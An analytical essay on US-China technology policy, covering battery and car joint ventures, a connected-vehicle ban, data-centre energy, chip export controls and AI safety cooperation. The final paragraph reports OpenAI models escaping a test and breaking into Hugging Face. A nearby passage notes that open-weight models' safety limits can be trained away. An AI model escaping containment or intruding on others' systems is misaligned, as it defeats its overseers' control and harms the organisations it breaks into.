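In 2018 Tesla agreed with Shanghai's government to build a factory there, which it owns outright. The city pressed it to work with Chinese suppliers. By 2022 the plant had localised more than 95% of its supply chain, according to a Tesla executive. One Chinese supplier, LK Group, and its Italian subsidiary helped Tesla develop the "giga press", a huge machine that casts large aluminium parts for cars. Chinese carmakers soon bought similar machines, some of them from LK, and cut their costs. Apple had a similar effect on phones. Its engineers taught new techniques to Chinese component makers, many of which now supply its Chinese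 rivals.

Chan's most distinctive proposal is that the United States should do the same to China, using access to its market to obtain investment and technology from leading Chinese companies where American firms lag, especially in batteries and electric cars. He assumes that these companies are ahead, that they want American customers enough to share know-how in exchange for access, and that American workers and suppliers can absorb that know-how. He does not specify terms beyond saying that the partnerships should be "carefully structured to maximize technology acquisition and job creation".

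In the Chinese cases, know-how spread through suppliers and staff at least as much as through official partners, so a formal joint venture achieves little by itself. These cases suggest that an American deal should require the Chinese company to make the difficult parts in the United States by set dates, buy from American suppliers and help them improve, and put Americans in engineering and management jobs. The government should be able to withdraw access if the company falls behind.

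It would also help if several Chinese companies competed for entry. John Minnich, a political scientist at the London School of Economics who has studied how rivalry between firms affects bargaining over technology, discussed with Keynes on a Financial Times podcast whether the West could copy the Chinese method. The Wire China's *Reverse Deng for professionals only* (2025) advises countries considering Chinese investment to copy China's strategy in full. That seems right, because a country that only invites investment may get an assembly plant and very little knowledge.

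### Technology in both directions

Some of this exchange is happening without a government bargain. In a January 2026 Financial Times essay, which Huanqiu carried in Chinese, Chan argues that technology increasingly flows both ways between China and the West. Volkswagen works with Chinese start-ups to get their electric-car platforms. Renault does not sell cars in China but is building a research centre in Shanghai to learn from the industry there. Western drug companies are paying for the rights to Chinese medicines, in deals worth more than $45 billion in the first five months of 2025. American developers use some of China's openly released AI models.

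In his earlier testimony, Chan wanted Washington to limit American high-tech companies' ability to open factories and research centres in China. Such a limit makes sense where American companies lead, but it could stop an American carmaker from learning as Renault does.

The most important American deal so far is Ford's use of CATL technology at its $3 billion battery plant in Marshall, Michigan. The plant makes lithium iron phosphate cells, which are relatively cheap because they contain no nickel or cobalt. Production began in October 2026, according to TechSpot's *Ford is using Chinese battery tech to build a cheaper EV pickup* (2026). In November, Ford (2026) announced its first shipment of cells, for prototypes of an electric pickup called the Fathom, and said its assembly lines could deliver 40 cells a minute. Full-scale manufacturing should begin in 2027, according to Kothari's *Ford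 Fathom’s LFP Batteries Begin Production In Michigan*. Asia Times gives another example, T1 Energy, which runs an American solar plant on licensed Chinese technology.

Ford owns and operates the Marshall plant, so its employees are learning to mass-produce a modern battery, which is much of what Chan wants. But licensing today's cell does not teach Ford how to design the next one, so it may have to return to CATL. Market access also had little to do with the deal. Chan told the commission that Chinese battery makers tended to license their technology in America because political opposition kept them from building factories. That opposition may therefore have given Ford more control than it would have had if Chinese investment had been welcome.

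### Obstacles in Beijing and Washington

China's commerce ministry has told carmakers to keep core electric-car technology in the country, which is close to what Chan wants Washington to tell American firms. The Economist's *The world wants Chinese tech. China is determined to keep it* (2026) reports that foreign leaders now worry that China is too good at keeping its best technology. Europe is already trying to obtain that technology through joint ventures. In *Europe’s bet on Chinese EV joint ventures may be solving yesterday’s problem*, the head of Renault China told Xu that Chinese carmakers would decide what to keep at home and what to produce elsewhere, much as German and French companies did thirty years ago.

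The United States also has less to offer foreign carmakers than China had in the 1990s. They could hardly ignore China then, whereas Chinese carmakers already sell across much of the world. Roomy (2026), writing for the Chinese site Ifeng, cites an estimate by the research firm Mobility Global that Chinese companies could sell up to 1.7 million cars a year in the United States by 2038 if it relaxed its restrictions. That is about 11% of the American market but less than a quarter of what China exported in 2025. High American prices make the market more valuable than its sales volume alone would indicate, and a company in a price war at home may badly want access. Even so, access looks like enough to persuade Chinese companies to build factories and share some know-how, but probably not their best technology.

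American promises are also hard to trust. On 11 September 2026 Trump said he would be "okay" with Chinese companies building cars in the United States, as AsiaOne's *Trump says he would be OK with China building cars in US* (2026) reports. In Chi's *US' open door for Chinese automakers little more than a verbal gesture* (2026), an industry official says a factory would take three or four years to build, by which time American policy might have changed. The article appeared in Chinese state media, but Chan makes the same point about American subsidies.

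Congress may soon block Chan's proposal for cars. Since January 2025 the United States has had a rule against Chinese connected cars, which exchange data over the internet. In early December 2026 members of both parties agreed on a bill that would ban the import, sale and manufacture of connected vehicles linked to China, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026). The ban would last 15 years, and the Commerce Department could extend it five years at a time. The House is due to vote in the week of 7 December, under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. Because the bill covers manufacture as well as imports, it would rule out the Chinese car factories that Chan's proposal needs.

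The bill's supporters have a serious security argument. A modern car carries cameras, microphones and location tracking, and its maker can change its software remotely, so a hostile government could use it to spy or to disable vehicles. Building the car in Ohio with American workers does not remove that risk, but American control of the software might reduce it. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, puts its own driving system into vehicles from the Chinese carmaker Zeekr. Kuo and Chan discussed this arrangement as an example of the two economies being drawn back together.

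Unlike cars, battery cells have no cameras and need no internet connection, so the security case against a battery plant like Ford's is much weaker, although the software that manages a battery needs more care. Chan groups batteries and cars together, but his proposal would be stronger if he separated them.

American carmakers have commercial reasons for wanting a ban too. In September six industry groups urged the administration to keep Chinese cars and car factories out, mainly because Chinese companies would bring their own supply chains instead of buying American parts. Shanghai dealt with the same problem by pressing Tesla to use local suppliers, and Washington could require Chinese carmakers to use American ones.

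Chan's objection to tariffs also applies to a ban, and he ends his testimony by warning against any protection that ignores markets abroad. China protected its own carmakers for decades, but they still had to compete with one another and with the foreign brands built in China. A ban until 2042, by contrast, would shield Detroit's carmakers from their most dangerous competitors. Nor would it help Ford or General Motors compete in Mexico, where Stumpf reports that Chinese cars are already popular, or in Canada, where they are starting to sell.

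## Energy, computing and export controls in the AI competition

In May 2025 Chan warned that Chinese cities might end up competing with each other for AI supremacy. But in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, his April 2026 testimony to the House Select Committee on China, he said that American companies clearly led in both AI models and compute, the processing power that trains and runs them. The best Chinese models were several months or more behind. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

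Chan told the committee that this lead would be decisive if all that mattered were compute and the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental task a human can. He thinks China is mostly competing in other areas. Its government wants AI in factories, hospitals, schools and laboratories. He told Hass (2026), in *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?*, that Chinese policymakers are "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled".

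One of the AI races is for efficiency, which Chinese companies pursue largely because they are short of chips. Many of their models activate only some of their parameters for each piece of text. Some also store each parameter in 4 bits instead of the usual 16, which cuts the memory needed for parameters by three-quarters. China also competes on adoption, by giving models away, and on physical uses such as robots, which draw on its existing suppliers for electric cars and phones. Chan concludes that the country that best turns AI into broad economic and social gains will win in the long run.

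### Three American gaps

Chan identifies three weaknesses in the American AI stack (the layers AI depends on, from energy and chips to data centres, models and applications). The most urgent is energy, where he wants faster permits, more resources for handling grid connection requests, and action on shortages of electrical equipment.

The second gap is in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. American companies make most of their money by charging for access to closed models, so they have little reason to give strong models away. Chan suggests financial or other incentives for releasing open models alongside closed ones. But his case is weakened by his own example of Airbnb, whose customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's open model, Qwen, because it is fast and cheap. If the aim is broad economic gain, the United States succeeds when an American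 company gets a good model for free. The better reason to subsidize an American alternative is to avoid depending on Chinese suppliers, and that doesn't require the alternative to be the world's most popular.

The third gap is compute for basic research. Companies now publish less of their best work, and university researchers can't afford to run experiments on the same scale. Chan proposes a national programme much larger than existing federal schemes. The case for public money is strongest here, because a company has little reason to fund research that may take fifteen years to produce a return and may benefit its rivals. But public spending can't come close to matching that of the companies. One per cent of the $650 billion would be $6.5 billion, most of the annual budget of the National Science Foundation. The programme would therefore have to concentrate on questions that researchers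 can answer without the largest models.

### Gigawatts and terawatt-hours

The International Energy Agency expects American data centres to use 426 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, more than double their 2024 use and about 9% of national demand. Chan contrasts this with China's ability to build power plants quickly. China added over 540 gigawatts of capacity in 2025, about 80% of it solar and wind.

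Those two figures can't be compared directly, because a gigawatt measures how fast a plant can produce electricity and a terawatt-hour measures how much it has produced. A 1 GW plant running at full capacity for all 8,760 hours of the year would generate 8.76 TWh. Real plants produce less, and solar panels produce much less because of night and cloud. A plant's capacity factor is the share of its maximum output that it actually generates.

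About 315 GW of the new Chinese capacity was solar, 120 GW was wind, and most of the rest was coal or gas. The yearly output in the table is an estimate based on the approximate performance of Chinese plants in 2024.

| Type | Added in 2025 | Equivalent hours at full output | Capacity factor | Yearly output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 315 GW | 1,200 | 14% | 380 TWh |
| Wind | 120 GW | 2,100 | 24% | 250 TWh |
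| Other, mostly coal and gas | 105 GW | 4,400 | 50% | 460 TWh |
| Total | 540 GW | 2,000 | 23% | 1,090 TWh |

The new plants from one year of Chinese building generate about two and a half times as much electricity a year as American data centres may need in 2030. That is less than a quarter of the roughly 4,700 TWh they would generate if they ran at full capacity all year.

Little of that electricity is available for AI. Chinese demand grows by roughly 500 TWh a year, and the grid already has trouble absorbing all the solar power it gets at midday. Chan also says, correctly, that China has added as much capacity in four years as the entire American grid has, but a gigawatt of China's 2025 additions produces only about 60% as much electricity as an average American gigawatt.

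The American problem is still serious, and the agency's forecast may be too low. Using 426 TWh in 2030 means drawing about 49 GW on average, roughly 28 GW more than in 2024. A fully equipped AI data centre costs very roughly $50 billion per gigawatt, so $650 billion a year could pay for 13 GW a year. At that rate, companies could add the 28 GW in little more than two years if they found the power.

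### Permits, queues and transformers

Getting permission for an American power project can take longer than building it. A long transmission line may cross federal land, several states and dozens of counties, and a lawsuit can reopen decisions that seemed final. The SunZia line, which carries wind power from New Mexico to Arizona, took 17 years to get from application to construction. Authority over these projects is divided among many bodies, which resembles what Chan found at Indian Railways, though he doesn't make the comparison.

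A new power plant also has to wait for a grid connection. Its developer applies to the grid operator, whose engineers work out how the plant would affect nearby lines and which upgrades the developer must pay for. Many developers file speculative applications, and when one withdraws, the engineers may have to redo their studies of the others. At the end of 2023, about 2,600 GW of proposed projects were waiting for connections, twice the capacity of all existing US power plants. Federal rules issued that year required operators to study projects in batches and penalize developers who withdraw late. Hiring more engineers, as Chan recommends, would speed up the studies but wouldn't add the transmission lines the grid lacks.

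Transformers raise voltage so that electricity can travel long distances, then lower it so that people can use it. By 2025, buyers of the largest ones commonly waited two to three years. Faster permits could lengthen that wait, since more projects would be ordering from the same few factories. Chan asks the government to deal with the shortage but doesn't say how. One option that fits his views on public risk-taking is for the government to guarantee that it will buy transformers if demand falls, which would make manufacturers more willing to expand.

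R. David Edelman, a former White House technology official, told Hass in June 2026 that the lead time for adding new energy to the American grid was "immense". Companies had announced a huge number of data centres, but far fewer were on their way to completion. He attributed much of this to permitting and some of it to finance, and he described growing local opposition. Some companies get around the grid by generating their own power, he said, citing SpaceX's Colossus data centres, which run on natural gas.

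### What export controls can do

China has plenty of power and too few chips. The scarcer of the two limits how much compute a country can use:

compute = min(*N* × *c*, *P* × *e*)

Here *N* is the number of chips, *c* is the performance of each, *P* is the power available and *e* is the performance per unit of power. A country that is short of either chips or power gains nothing from adding more of the other.

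The power plants China added in 2025 should supply about 125 GW on average, far more than its new AI chips would need. Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026, and Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, plans to deliver 500,000. If each needs 1.5 kilowatts, roughly what a chip in Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system draws with its share of the networking, all 1.25 million would use less than 2 GW. Abundant power does let China make do with worse chips. CloudMatrix links 384 of them to outperform a 72-chip Nvidia system, but it delivers less than twice the performance while using nearly four times the power.

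Dmitri Alperovitch, who co-founded the security company CrowdStrike, believes that chips will decide the AI race. The same view appears in the headline of Mallaby's interview with ChinaTalk's founder, Jordan Schneider, *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*. China has talented engineers and can build power plants faster than any other country, so advanced chips are the main input to AI that Washington can still withhold. This is a good argument for export controls, the legal limits on selling advanced chips and the machines that make them.

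Chan agrees that the export controls are slowing China now. They make it hard for Chinese labs to train large models and keep Chinese factories from buying the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. The factories must print each fine layer in several passes with older machines, which raises costs and ruins more chips. For example, if each pass succeeded 95% of the time, all four passes in a four-pass layer would succeed only 81% of the time.

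Chan objects that the controls also drive China to build a chip industry that no longer depends on the United States. Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, but Chinese companies had nearly 41% by 2025. He expects individual Chinese chips to remain well behind Nvidia's but to become good enough for many uses. He doubts that the controls will halt China's progress in the long run and thinks they may even speed up its chipmaking.

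The market figures are weaker evidence for this than they seem. A local company gains share when the government bans its best competitor, even if its products don't improve. China had also set out in 2014, long before the main controls, to lead the world in chips by 2030, so some of the effort would have happened anyway. Edelman suggested that American restrictions might have strengthened the nationalists in Beijing, but added that "we may never know".

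Chan also treats export controls on chips and on chipmaking machines together, although their effects differ. A ban on selling finished chips gives Huawei customers, while a ban on selling the machines makes it harder for Huawei to supply them. His worry about spurring a rival is therefore a much stronger argument against the chip ban. Controls on the machines may well encourage China to develop its own, but doing so is slow. Chinese researchers have built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, which Chan thinks is probably years away from commercial use.

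In 2025 Chan supported expanding export controls. In 2026 he told Congress to keep using them but to put "the bulk of our efforts" into American AI. He still wants to keep American technology away from China's military. His advice to strengthen American AI is sound, because the United States would benefit from cheap power and better research even without a rival. But it can pursue both AI investment and export controls, since blocking a chip sale does not delay a power line. The change of emphasis therefore makes sense mainly if the controls themselves do harm or use up political attention.

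### Adoption and the strongest model

Electricity is a good precedent for Chan's claim that wide use matters most. Factories gained little from it until their owners rebuilt them around electric motors, decades after the first power stations opened. Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, made a similar argument to Kurtz-Phelan (2026) in *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*. He said the AI race may depend less on who builds the smartest model first than on which country puts AI to work across its economy.

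It is less clear that China is winning at adoption. Chan's main evidence is that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in downloads on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. But downloads are free, and a downloaded model may go unused. Chan acknowledges that American companies earn far more from their models, and their paying customers presumably find those models useful. Revenue, however, understates the value of free models. Edelman says that some American companies are uneasy about Chinese models but use them because they cost 5% as much.

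Adoption also requires compute. AI agents can work for hours on a single task, using processing power throughout, and Chan told Hass that they rely heavily on compute. A chip shortage therefore limits how widely China can use AI as well as how large a model it can train. This makes compute more important to the race Chan describes than his testimony suggests.

The bigger challenge to his view is that a strong model can help build its successor. By late 2026 AI was doing a growing share of the work at the leading American labs. Suppose the leader starts six months ahead and its models double its pace of research, while the follower's pace stays the same. In the next year the leader makes two years of progress at the old pace and the follower makes one, so the gap grows from six months to eighteen. The leader can then use its better models to find cheaper ways of running AI, which would erode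 China's advantage in efficiency too.

China's pace as the follower may change. Chinese labs have their own AI assistants, and Chinese developers are keen users of Anthropic's Claude. Some labs also practise distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chan wants to stop large covert distillation campaigns, but he argues that distillation can't fully explain China's progress, since Chinese researchers publish real innovations that American researchers recognize. If American labs kept their best models to themselves, Chinese labs would get less help from all of these sources except their own research.

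In March, the best American model was only slightly ahead of the best Chinese one in ordinary use. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the lead at 39 points, or 2.7%, according to Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026). Such ratings come from people choosing between two anonymous answers, and on the usual scale a 39-point lead means they prefer the stronger model about 56% of the time. The ratings are poor evidence of how the models compare at research, since two models can answer everyday questions about equally well and differ greatly on a task that takes days.

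Chan is probably right about most of the economy, where wide use of a good, cheap model matters more than having a brilliant one in a laboratory. He is less convincing about fields where a lead of a few months can matter a great deal. He concedes this for cyber operations, and told Hass that it would be bad for the United States if China had a model on the level of Anthropic's Mythos first. If AI research is another such field, export controls are more valuable than he allows, because they give the United States more time now, even though they lead to a stronger Chinese chip industry later.

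### Slowing down and shared safety rules

By September 2026 the heads of several American AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Chan and his Brookings colleague Elham Tabassi discussed the dangers of runaway AI and the rivalry with China on Brookings' *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026). Chan's earlier arguments support different answers to that question. If wide adoption decides the contest, delaying frontier AI by a few months does the United States little harm. But if the country needs to stay ahead in cyber operations, it can't safely pause alone for longer than its lead, which Chan put at several months or more in April.

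China also shows little sign of slowing down. Gao Wen, who sits on a national committee that advises Beijing on AI strategy, told a Hong Kong forum on 2 December that "development is paramount", according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026). In the United States, House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that a moratorium would cost the country its edge over China. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who regard both sides of the American debate over slowing down as attempts to contain China.

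Chan's own proposals are more modest than a joint slowdown. He set them out in May 2026 in Hass and Chan's interview *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* and at more length in the essay *AI risks from non-state actors*. He assumes that both governments want to keep terrorists and criminals from using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and that this shared interest doesn't depend on trust. He suggests nonbinding safety guidelines for powerful models, limited exchange of information about attempted misuse, and an emergency hotline. Common guidelines would discourage what he calls "safety arbitrage", in which an attacker looks for the least restrictive model in either country.

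Michael O'Hanlon, a Brookings defence scholar, replied in the same collection that AI is harder to regulate than nuclear weapons, because computers lack the large, distinctive facilities that inspectors can look for. This matters less for Chan's nonbinding guidelines, which need no inspectors, than for a treaty, but it means neither side would know whether the other was following the guidelines.

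Open-weight models are a bigger problem for the plan because someone who downloads one can train away its safety limits, and its developer can't see what they ask it. Guidelines and information-sharing therefore work best for closed models, which run on a company's own computers. Yet Chan wants Washington to subsidize open models. He could reconcile the two goals by making the subsidies depend on tests for dangerous abilities before release, when a company can still decide to withhold the model.

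The hotline avoids most of these difficulties. The two governments are already moving forward with a similar channel for emergency incidents, along with a formal AI dialogue, according to Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?*. Chan argues for a hotline because an attacker might disguise a strike as the other country's work. It could also help when there is no human attacker. Mallaby describes how OpenAI models escaped from a test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, which then used a Chinese model to investigate. If the models had broken into a Chinese bank instead, Washington would have needed a fast and credible way to tell Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack.
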